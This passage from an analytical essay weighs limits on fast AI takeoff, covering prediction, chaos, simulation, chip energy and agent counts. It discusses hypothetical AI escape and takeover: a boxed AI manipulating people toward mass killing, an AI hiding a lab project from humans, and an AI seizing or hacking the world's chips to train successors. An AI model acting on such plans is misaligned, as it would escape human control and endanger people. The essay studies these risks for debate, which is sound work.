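Small simulations can still predict well. Sotala cited a forecasting tournament in which the best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Many spent only a few hours a day on a large number of questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. Sotala concluded that an AI that could consider more causes could improve on human prediction without an exponential increase in computation. He therefore thought it plausible that an AI could reach superhuman ability within days or weeks.

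The argument gives good reason to think that useful prediction often takes far less work than simulation, but it supports this less strongly for predictions about individual people. Sotala reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of how well experts in different professions perform. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges do well, while parole officers, personnel selectors, court judges and clinical psychologists, who all have to judge individuals, do badly.

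Sotala attributed such differences largely to feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but other professionals may never learn whether they were right. He thought an AI could get feedback from the huge record of human conversation online, and noted that software had already used people's Facebook "likes" to describe their personalities slightly better than their friends could. But a record of past negotiations only contains people's answers to the messages they received, not what the same seller would have said to the other 999 drafts.

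### Winning with little prediction

Some agents beat their opponents without predicting them closely. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each option at random a third of the time will break even on average against anyone. Any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result, whatever the opponent does, and a program can look for it by playing against itself.

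Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm (2019) used self-play to build Pluribus, a program for six-player poker. It computed a basic strategy in eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $150 to rent. During a game, it searched a few moves ahead and then assumed that each opponent would continue with either the basic strategy or one of three variants, biased toward folding, calling or raising. It never ran a model of the particular person it was playing. Over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, it won about five big blinds, the larger of the game's two compulsory bets, per hundred hands.

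Samuel Sokota and colleagues (2025) had similar success with Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. Their program also learned by playing itself and searched during the game. They reported that it played far better than the best humans and that training it cost a few thousand dollars.

Negotiation lacks the exact rules that let a program play itself millions of times at poker or Stratego. A steel sale can also benefit both sides, and then there may be many stable outcomes, with no strategy that is safe against everyone. Even in six-player poker, the guarantee no longer holds, and Pluribus's success is an experimental result. A safe strategy also doesn't take full advantage of a weak opponent, such as a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock and would lose every round to paper.

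Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had real people rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rate it again. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. The AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

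The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it wrote. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted one. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor.

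None of this required much computing. The AI would write about 2,500 tokens in a typical conversation. With a model of the size assumed for the steel negotiation, that takes 7.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about 1/16,000 of the computing needed for the buyer's 20,000 rollouts. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade by giving information, and a reply in under a second leaves little time to test hundreds of drafts on a simulated listener.

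In another experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

The AI in the study may still have had a model of its listeners, learned from training text that showed what sorts of arguments people find convincing. The study also doesn't show how much a more detailed prediction of each listener would have added. Its participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and after five to ten months the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A steel negotiator has a budget and a boss, and a large number of facts might not persuade her.

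### New and hostile cases

An approximate model learns mostly from ordinary cases, so it may fail when something unusual happens, which is often when a prediction matters most. Meng's results support part of this objection. The small model's acceptance rate was at least 93 percent for numbers and mathematical operators, but 79 percent for words such as "wait" and "however", which often mark a point where the large model reconsiders. With a draft model from another family, it fell to 44 percent. Extra training aimed at these points didn't help. Acceptance was slightly higher in the second half of long texts than in the first, so length itself wasn't a problem.

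Prediction also gets worse on unfamiliar material. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Dropout Sampling for Semantic Token Acceptance in Speculative Decoding*, tested a draft model trained on English text to predict a 70-billion-parameter model. On Korean questions, the large model accepted markedly shorter runs of the draft model's guesses. The answers stayed good because the large model still checked the guesses, but the method saved less time.

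They also tested a system that accepts some mismatched tokens if a small judge model, trained on mathematics, classifies the difference as harmless. On a test of following instructions, the judge accepted about as many tokens as before, but the answers got worse, so a user could not have detected the problem from the acceptance rate.

SimBench reports a similar weakness in models that predict people. When predicting how people answer questions about manipulativeness or belief in conspiracies, even the best models often did worse than a guess that splits the answers evenly among the options. Hu and colleagues link this to the training that discourages models from expressing such views. A buyer facing a seller who bluffs well would have good reason to worry about this weakness.

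None of these tests included an agent that was trying to mislead the model predicting it, so they don't measure how badly an approximate model would predict such an agent. The game programs did face opponents who wanted to fool them, but the programs succeeded by choosing strategies that didn't depend on predicting those opponents accurately.

A planner also creates difficult cases by searching. Suppose one draft in 100 would win the steel buyer a very low price, and a small model classifies 95 percent of drafts correctly. Out of 1,000 drafts, the model will select nine or ten of the ten that work, along with about 50 that don't, so about five out of six of its selections will be wrong.

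If the buyer has a copy of the negotiator, it can run the copy twenty times on each recommended draft. This takes about 1,200 rollouts instead of 20,000, and finds nearly all the good drafts as long as the small model's mistakes are random. If the negotiator is human, the buyer has no copy to run and can only find out whether a draft works by sending it to her. She will remember what it said.

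## What more computing cannot predict or replace

Even with unlimited computing power, the steel buyer could get the negotiator's reply wrong. A tiny error in its model of her brain might grow until the prediction was useless, or her boss might have set her lowest price in an email the buyer never saw. Engineers have similar problems when a real material or rocket behaves differently from the simulated one.

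### How small errors grow

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a 2023 paper for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson argued that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict, however much computing it has.

Heninger (2023) worked through an example from pinball. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the ball bounces between them until it escapes. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between each pair of disks is 5 cm.

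Imagine two balls heading for the same disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit the curved edge at slightly different points, so they bounce off in slightly different directions, at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they have crossed the 5 cm to the next disk, the distance between them is at least:

L × 2d/R = 5d

The distance grows at least fivefold with every bounce, so after N bounces it is at least 5^N × d. An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across, and 5¹² is about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom grows to at least 2.4 cm in twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hit the next disk in the centre, the other would miss it.

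A phone could calculate hundreds of bounces from an exact starting point, but nobody can launch or measure a ball that precisely. Below the size of an atom, quantum mechanics also limits precision, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

In any system of this kind, an error δ grows to δ·e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the growth rate. If a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches size Δ, it lasts for:

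T = ln(Δ/δ)/λ

Each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by the same amount, ln 2/λ. In the pinball example, λ is ln 5 per bounce, so each halving adds ln 2/ln 5, or about 0.43 of a bounce. A player who reduced the error from a thousandth of a millimetre to the size of an atom would be 10,000 times as precise, but could predict only about twelve bounces instead of six. Predicting 24 would require an error thousands of times smaller than a proton.

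Weather forecasts may have a stricter limit. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that errors in large weather systems double about every three days, while errors in individual clouds double faster and errors in small eddies faster still. The small errors then spread to the larger scales. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km wide in the best global models, and treat the air in each box as uniform. Halving the width of the boxes leaves errors only at smaller scales, but those errors grow faster. In Palmer's example, a model that forecasts well for seven days gains half as much time from each halving as from the one before:

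7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days

Halving the width of the boxes quadruples their number and usually requires halving the time step, so it takes about eight times as much computing. Five halvings would take about 33,000 times as much and extend the forecast to 13.8 days. Unlimited computing after that would add only five hours. Palmer notes that nobody has proved that the equations for fluids impose such a limit.

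Forecasters deal with the uncertainty by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and reporting how many predict rain. Aid agencies use these probabilities to decide whether to send supplies before a storm. The steel buyer similarly runs a copy of a negotiator twenty times to estimate how often she would accept.

### Chaos in brains and language models

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews evidence that brains contain chaotic dynamics. Single neurons can fire chaotically, both in experiments and in the equations that describe them. In one group of connected neurons from guinea pigs, the uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

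The same neurons can often switch between regular and chaotic firing. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to each flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second, its response repeats every two flashes, above twelve it repeats every four, and above fifteen it becomes chaotic. In rabbits, the neurons that process smells normally fire chaotically, but they settle into a regular rhythm when the rabbit smells something it has learned to recognise.

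The evidence for chaos in the brain as a whole is weaker. Electrical recordings during epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal activity show chaos, because some kinds of random noise look very similar to it.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate physically possible copy would stop matching it within about a second. The doubling times alone don't establish that figure. An error of one part in a million reaches full size after about twenty doublings, which take 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the guinea pig rate but 6 to 10 seconds at the seizure rate. All these times are far shorter than the ten minutes a negotiator might spend thinking about an offer.

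But two brains can differ in when their neurons fire and still reach the same decision. AI Impacts explains that chaos at a small scale doesn't affect behavior if it averages out at a larger one. For atomic noise to make a decision unpredictable, every level from molecules to whole networks of neurons has to amplify it, and nobody has shown that every level does. In the digital-twin study, people who retook a survey after two weeks repeated about 81 percent of their answers, so at least some of what they thought was stable.

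RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis by two neuroscientists at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. The analysis suggests that brains may use chaos to calculate probabilities, such as how likely an object is to be in a certain place, given what a person sees and hears.

If the negotiator's decision depends on amplified noise, a perfect brain emulation would produce only one of the replies she might have given. The buyer could run it many times to estimate the odds of each reply. That works if the odds are stable, but Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems the odds change unpredictably. Simple rules of thumb may then predict better than a detailed simulation, just as historical averages predict the weather better than simulations do beyond about ten days.

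AI negotiators can have a similar problem. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of the steps can change the answer. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 equals 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) equals 0, because the computer rounds away the 1. A language model runs on thousands of processors at once, which may add the same numbers in a different order each time. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the model amplifies these differences until its behavior becomes unpredictable. Programmers can prevent this by fixing the order of the operations, but this usually slows the model down. The steel buyer can do that for its own copy of the seller's AI, but can't control how the seller runs the original.

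### Winning without a forecast

Heninger acknowledged that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professional players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores points, and get it back on the flippers, mostly keeping it away from the disks. Heninger took this as support for his view, since players have to avoid the part of the board where they can't predict the ball's path. But his calculation doesn't put any limit on the score, because a player who can keep repeating a safe shot doesn't need to know where the ball would go after twelve bounces.

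Plans that work whatever the negotiator does have the same advantage. If the steel buyer keeps a month's supply in the warehouse, the exact day the negotiator answers matters very little.

A planner can also control an unstable system without forecasting it far ahead. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes a saying attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. For example, people balancing a broom on one hand can't predict how it will sway ten seconds from now, but they can move their hand each time it starts to fall.

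The same method would work on the pinball. Suppose a camera can locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, and magnets can push it back on course after every bounce. That error grows to about half a millimetre by the next disk, and the magnets then correct it, so the ball can keep bouncing between the disks indefinitely. Without the magnets, the error would reach the radius of a disk after three or four bounces.

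AI Impacts notes that this kind of control requires corrections that arrive faster than the errors grow and act on the same things as the disturbances. Complete control of a brain could therefore require precise microscopic inputs more than once a second, which AI Impacts considers impossible. But the steel buyer can read each reply, adjust its next offer, and stop when the price is low enough, all without controlling the negotiator's neurons.

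Chaos rules out plans that depend on a long chain of exact human reactions. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a series of events that ends with tiny factories killing everyone. No amount of intelligence could plan that chain in advance. To correct its plan along the way, the AI would have to stay in contact with people, which would give them more chances to notice what it was doing.

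These limits don't show that people could keep up with a much more capable AI. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that high intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones, because detailed predictions become unreliable further into the future. They cited Swedish data showing that doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Barak and Edelman concluded that humans using narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligent one. AI Impacts considered this unlikely, though it accepted that chaos reduces the AI's advantage. Many things people do badly aren't inherently unpredictable, and intelligence can still help with chaotic systems. The AI persuaders described earlier outperformed expert debaters without predicting each listener's exact response.

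### Information the planner doesn't have

A planner may also fail because it lacks information about the present. In the Understanding AI article *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that an accurate simulation requires a large amount of real-world data. He was responding to the idea that an AI could practise real-world tasks in a simulation, much as chess programs improve by playing themselves.

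Lee's main example was Waymo, which makes self-driving cars. In 2021 the company said its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. The cars crashed much less often than human drivers, but they still had trouble with unusual traffic and directions from police officers. To accurately simulate an officer directing traffic, Waymo would have to simulate the officer's brain as well as the gestures. When Lee wrote, the company's driverless service didn't use freeways. Waymo has since added freeway rides, after driving many more miles on real roads.

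Many other problems offer less data. If China wanted an AI to plan an invasion of Taiwan, the AI would need to know where Taiwan's troops were, what secret weapons its allies had, and how soldiers on both sides felt about fighting. The AI couldn't deduce these facts from general principles, and China couldn't stage practice invasions to check the AI's simulation. Lee made the same point about negotiating a contract, where much of the difficulty comes from not knowing what other people are thinking.

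Suppose a buyer has taken account of every clue it has about the lowest price a steel negotiator will accept, and the 64 whole-dollar prices from $650 to $713 a ton are still equally likely. Its best guess has a 1 in 64 chance of being right. Even unlimited computing can't improve on those odds, though a buyer with too little computing might get them wrong.

New information can quickly improve the buyer's odds of guessing the negotiator's lowest price. If she truthfully said whether she would accept $681, her answer would rule out half the possibilities, and six such answers would reveal the exact price. But she has good reasons not to answer truthfully, and she may end the talks if the buyer keeps asking. The buyer could also look for evidence in her company's shipping records or past contracts. An AI could read far more of these than a person could, so it might begin with better odds, but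 the records might not reveal what her boss told her this morning.

Lee's argument is strongest against training an AI entirely in an invented world, and weaker against an AI that learns from the enormous record of human activity or acts in the real world and observes the results. But acting in the real world takes time, which matters a lot if a takeoff is supposed to last only days or months.

### Can simulation replace the laboratory?

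An AI inventing a new material could try to save this time by simulating the atoms. The physical laws are well understood, and in principle the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, describes how the electrons in any ordinary material behave.

Solving the Schrödinger equation directly is infeasible for all but the smallest systems. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. If each electron can be at any point on a coarse grid, ten points wide in each of three directions, there are 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, possible arrangements. A solution must assign a number to each arrangement, and there are more arrangements than atoms in the observable universe.

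Chemists and physicists use approximations instead. One of the simplest, the local density approximation, treats the electrons around each point as if they were part of a uniform cloud. The computing it needs typically grows as N³, where N is the number of electrons. The GW method represents the interactions between electrons more accurately and needs computing that grows roughly as N⁴. For small molecules, chemists often use the still more accurate CCSD(T) method, which needs computing that grows as N⁷.

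The exponent strongly affects how many more atoms can be simulated with extra computing. Simulating k times as many atoms of the same kind takes k³ times as much computing with N³ scaling and k⁷ times as much with N⁷ scaling. A million times more computing therefore allows 100 times as many atoms with N³ scaling, but only about seven times as many with N⁷.

| Growth in computing | Atoms possible with a million times more computing | Computing needed for ten times as many atoms |
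|---|---|---|
| N | 1,000,000 times as many | 10 times as much |
| N² | 1,000 times | 100 times |
| N³ | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| N⁴ | about 32 times | 10,000 times |
| N⁷ | about 7 times | 10,000,000 times |

Suppose a calculation for 100 electrons takes one minute with the local density approximation and 100 minutes with GW. For 1,000 electrons, the local density approximation would take 17 hours and GW would take two years. For 10,000 electrons, they would take two years and 19,000 years.

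Extra computing also doesn't remove the error in the approximation itself. A material's band gap is a range of energies that its electrons can't have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. The local density approximation often gets the gap wrong by a factor of two or more. In 2006 Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev tested a refined version of GW that was much more accurate but still off by about 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide. A real sample can also contain impurities that the simulation leaves out, so even an exact solution might describe the wrong material.

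These simulations mainly help narrow the options, as a small model did with the steel buyer's drafts. If a quick simulation rejects 90 percent of 10,000 candidate materials, and a slower one rejects 90 percent of the rest, a laboratory has to make and test only 100. The tests will catch most of the bad candidates that got through.

A plan to build a new kind of machine from molecules depends much more on accurate predictions. The designers have to predict how each part folds, how the parts affect one another, and how the whole machine behaves in its surroundings. An error at one step can ruin the next. If the designers can't make these predictions accurately enough, they have to build prototypes and fix them. An AI that wanted to keep such a project secret would also have to rent laboratories and deal with people who might become suspicious.

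### Naam's scaling argument and Gwern's reply

In 2014 the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam used computational chemistry to argue against a fast AI takeoff. Computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times since the 1950s, but chemical simulation was still hard because the work grew quickly with the size of the problem. Naam thought designing intelligence was probably similar. If the work grew with the square of the intelligence being designed, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

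Gwern pointed out that this can't be right, because an AI can match its own intelligence just by copying itself. But a consistent version of Naam's model can still show progress slowing. Suppose a team with ability 1 builds an AI with ability 2. If difficulty grows as the square of ability, this takes 2² = 4 units of work. Designers with ability a can do 4a units of work in the same time on the same hardware, so they can build an AI with ability √(4a). Successive generations of AI have abilities of 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and never get past 4. If difficulty grows exponentially with ability, ability levels off at about 3.1. If difficulty grows in proportion to ability, each generation is twice as capable as the last.

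Gwern objected mainly that the model holds resources fixed. With ten times as much hardware, the designers in this example could do 40a units of work, and the limit would rise from 4 to 40. A limit also doesn't have to be close to human ability. An AI that stopped improving when it was four times as good at AI research as the team that built it could still change the world a great deal.

Gwern also argued that how hard a problem is in general is a poor guide to how well an agent can do in practice. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, is hard to solve exactly. But by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. Constant factors also matter. If the computing needed grows as the cube of a problem's size, an agent with software and hardware a thousand times faster can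 solve a problem ten times as large in the same time, even though the growth rate is the same for every agent. An agent can also sometimes change the problem, as when a warehouse robot with poor vision follows barcodes on the floor.

Small advantages can also add up. Gwern compared the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of about 2882, with a 2016 program rated 3358. The standard rating formula gives the program an expected score of about 94 percent per game. If no games ended in draws, it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. A shipping company that planned its deliveries 1 or 2 percent more efficiently than its rivals could gain a lot, since profit margins in shipping are often only a few percent.

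These replies defeat the claim that hard problems must keep AI close to human ability, but they are less effective against the claim that AI will need experiments. In the travelling salesman problem, software can calculate a lower limit on the length of the shortest route, and so limit how far an approximate answer can be from the best one, without a physical test. For a new material or drug, researchers usually have to measure the real thing to find out how large the error in a prediction is.

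Protein folding illustrates both points. Naam used it as an example of a problem that can be exponentially hard, but in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. It learned patterns from about 170,000 known protein structures instead of simulating the motion of every atom. Scientists had worked out those structures over decades, mostly through laboratory experiments.

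### Simulators that learn from data

AI weather models use a similar shortcut by learning from records of past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. Several forecast about as well as conventional models. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) tested whether six AI models had also learned how quickly tiny errors grow.

Selz and Craig began with five slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021, a day of strong storms over North America. They shrank the differences to a thousandth of their usual size and ran each AI model from all five starting points. For comparison, they used a conventional model with a grid fine enough to simulate storm clouds directly. In that model, the tiny differences grew rapidly in areas of storms and heavy rain, then spread to larger weather systems.

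None of the AI models reproduced this rapid growth in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid growth, as if the weather were more predictable than it is. In others the differences did grow quickly, but because of numerical noise, and some of these models gave significantly different results on a different type of processor. The size and design of the models made little difference, so Selz and Craig thought the training data were probably responsible. After an earlier test of one of the models, Palmer had suggested that the smallest-scale errors in real weather data are already about as large as they can get, so the training data contain no examples of their growth.

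The test used only one starting date and doesn't show that the models make bad everyday forecasts. But learned simulators, like the approximate models of people and AI systems, can be wrong about situations missing from their data. Rocket engineers face the same danger. Lee noted that a rocket can fail because fuel sloshes in its tank or because someone orders a part that can't withstand the heat. A simulator can predict such a failure only if it includes the cause, and its designers may not know the cause until a real rocket fails.

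Better simulation can still save a lot of time. If developing a new alloy takes ten rounds of laboratory tests, each lasting two weeks, and simulation replaces eight of them, testing takes four weeks instead of twenty. The laboratory can't run the last two rounds at the same time if the second depends on the results of the first.

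## Energy, chips and the number of agents that can run

Laboratory tests take time that more computing can't remove, and the computing itself takes energy and hardware. Physics sets a minimum for the energy, but current chips use far more. For now, the number of AI agents that can run at once depends on how many chips, and especially how much memory, manufacturers can produce.

### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

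Landauer's principle, which Carlsmith used for one of his brain estimates, also applies to chips. To see where it comes from, imagine a box containing a single molecule of gas. The box stores a 0 if the molecule is in the left half and a 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means putting the molecule in the left half, whichever side it started on. One way to do this is to slowly push a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle of the box.

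At temperature T, the molecule exerts an average pressure of kT/V on the piston, where V is the volume and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The work needed to halve the volume is this pressure added up over the whole push:

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

The molecule has the same average energy at the end, because its temperature hasn't changed, so all the work turns into heat in the surroundings. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to:

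1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

No other method can do better on average, because erasing the bit halves the number of states the memory could be in. This lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much.

A reliable computer needs more energy than this, because heat can flip bits by accident. In a simple model, an energy barrier E separates 0 from 1, and heat carries the bit over the barrier with a probability of about e^(−E/kT) each time the bit switches. If E is only kT ln 2, the probability is one half, and the memory is useless. A barrier of one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) reduces the probability to about one in 6 × 10¹⁶. Even then, a chip with 100 billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, would make more than a thousand errors every second.

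Landauer's minimum applies only to steps that lose information. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so nobody can work out from a 0 what the inputs were. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, and could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum.

### How far chips can still improve

Nvidia's GB300, one of the main AI chips of 2026, can do about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on four-bit numbers and draws up to about 1,400 watts. Each operation therefore takes about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, over 30 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit.

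The energy use of a whole fleet looks even further above the minimum. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and estimates that they held the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. That is about 1,100 watts per H100 equivalent. An H100 can do up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, each operation takes about 1.1 × 10⁻¹² joules, or 400 million times the minimum.

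These ratios overstate the room for improvement, because one arithmetic operation erases many bits. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes several hundred logic gates, most of which lose information. If each multiplication erases 500 bits, the gap shrinks from a factor of 400 million to about 800,000.

This is close to the figure in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper estimates that chips could improve about a hundredfold with the current kind of technology, and about a millionfold if they approached Landauer's limit. OpenAI's 2025 fleet could run on 19 megawatts after a hundredfold improvement and on 1.9 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle uses, after a millionfold improvement.

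Human engineers have taken years to make smaller gains. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100, a chip from 2016, at about 5.5 times the price. The GB300 came out roughly nine years after the P100 and is 37 times more cost-effective. At the same rate, a hundredfold improvement would take more than eleven years.

### Is the brain already near the limit?

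Yudkowsky has argued that the brain's energy efficiency leaves much room for improvement. Neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before they can fire again. He estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows at its temperature.

Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that nobody could build a reliable computer that much more efficient without giving up something else. Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second on ten watts:

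10 / 10¹⁴ = 10⁻¹³ joules, or about 600,000 electronvolts

Dividing this by half a million leaves little more than one electronvolt per operation. That is barely enough to protect a single bit from heat, and a synapse does more than erase a bit. A reversible computer might work with so little energy, but Cannell expects such a machine would be much larger, slower or more vulnerable to errors, and engineers haven't solved basic problems such as synchronizing its parts.

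By Cannell's figures, the brain is also far more efficient than current hardware. He treats its activity as equivalent to about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second on a chip. At ten watts, that is 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, about a thousand times what OpenAI's data centers could achieve at the end of 2025. With Carlsmith's central estimate and a 20-watt brain, the brain is about 55 times as efficient as those data centers.

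Landauer's principle limits computation per joule, but developers can do more computation by buying more energy. A one-gigawatt data center uses as much power as 50 million brains at 20 watts each, so it could do far more computation than a person even if each operation took a thousand times as much energy as in a brain.

The principle also doesn't determine how many operations a task needs. An AI that rewrote its own code wouldn't change the physics of its chips, but it might get the same answer with a tenth of the arithmetic. Cannell thinks there is little room for such savings either, because evolution arrived at similar neural circuits in several separate lineages, and human researchers then arrived at neural networks too. This is much weaker evidence than his energy calculation. It may show that neural networks are a good design, but it doesn't rule out training or running one with far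 less computation.

Cannell points out that an AI can get much more hardware within days only by taking over existing chips, because new ones take months or years to arrive. In 2023, he counted fewer than a million high-end AI chips in the world, which together could do about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. If training a human-level AI takes 10²⁶ FLOP and each further level takes ten times as much as the one before, an AI that seized every chip would need ten days to train a successor one level higher. If human-level training takes only 10²⁴ FLOP, the AI could get two levels higher in little more than a day.

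The world now has far more chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, which could do about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP a day at full speed. The step that took ten days in Cannell's calculation would take about 14 hours if one AI could control every AI chip on earth and make them work together efficiently. Cannell doubted both conditions, and thought that if training couldn't be spread across distant sites, the useful compute would be 10 to 100 times smaller.

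Growth in the largest developers' computing fleets also reduces what an AI could gain by hacking. OpenAI had roughly a tenth of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so an AI that started with all of OpenAI's compute could increase it at most about tenfold by taking the rest, compared with the ten-thousandfold gain in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario.

### From chips to workers

Hardware that can train a model can usually run many copies of it. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, so hardware that trained a model on 10 trillion tokens in 90 days could, at the same efficiency, generate about 30 trillion tokens in the next 90. That would be enough for 110,000 copies, each writing 35 tokens a second. *Counting AGIs* quotes an older estimate of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 running in parallel at ten words a second.

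In the 2025 study that supplied GPT-5's figures for the steel negotiation, Epoch AI tried to estimate how many human workers the copies of a model are equivalent to. It first estimated how many tokens OpenAI generates per day. Dividing 10²⁵ FLOP a day by 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token gives between about 17 and 100 trillion tokens. Epoch AI also made an estimate from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about four billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for software that calls the model directly gives 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

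The next step was to estimate how many tokens equal a day's human work. People think at around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The alternative was to use the 100,000 to one million tokens that GPT-5 typically needed for software tasks that take a person an hour. The answers differ a great deal, and an older method based on the brain gives a much lower one:

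| What counts as a worker | Amount per day | Workers on OpenAI's hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| GPT-5 doing eight hours of software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI used the two token methods to estimate that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It described the brain-based figure of 100,000 as around 500 times smaller, but it is only 70 times smaller.

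Part of that gap comes from the length of the working day, because the brain method counts 24 hours of thinking while the token methods count eight. Using eight hours for both raises the brain method's number of workers to about 350,000 and shrinks the gap to 20-fold. The rest comes from how little computation a language model needs. At 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, even eight million tokens take only a twelfth of the computation that the brain estimate implies for an eight-hour day.

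These workers can do only the tasks that GPT-5 can do, so OpenAI couldn't replace seven million employees with them. But where GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's work, the work would cost $1 to $10 instead of $50 to $100. The world's workforce is several hundred times larger than seven million, but only about 10,000 people worked at the leading AI companies, which could assign many of the digital workers to AI research.

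Modelling other agents would reduce the number of AI workers that could run. If it multiplied the computing each worker needed by 5, the hardware that could otherwise run 7 million workers would run 1.4 million.

### Why memory sets the number of agents

A year later, Epoch AI published a much larger estimate for the whole industry. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a report by Jason Li, who estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models.

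*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 2025 through 2027. HBM consists of memory chips stacked next to the processor so that data can move between them quickly. Because a shortage of HBM limits the production of AI chips, Li and Bye used the projected shipments to calculate how many GB300s, or equivalent chips, manufacturers could make.

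Memory also limits how many agents each chip can run. Like the steel buyer's rollouts, all the agents on a rack can share the model's parameters, but each needs its own stored results for the text it has read, which take up about 35 kilobytes per token for Kimi K2.6. Agents on long tasks accumulate a lot of text. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Li's later work, Epoch AI rates chips for agents by assuming a history of 262,000 tokens. For Kimi K2.6, that would take about 9.2 gigabytes per agent.

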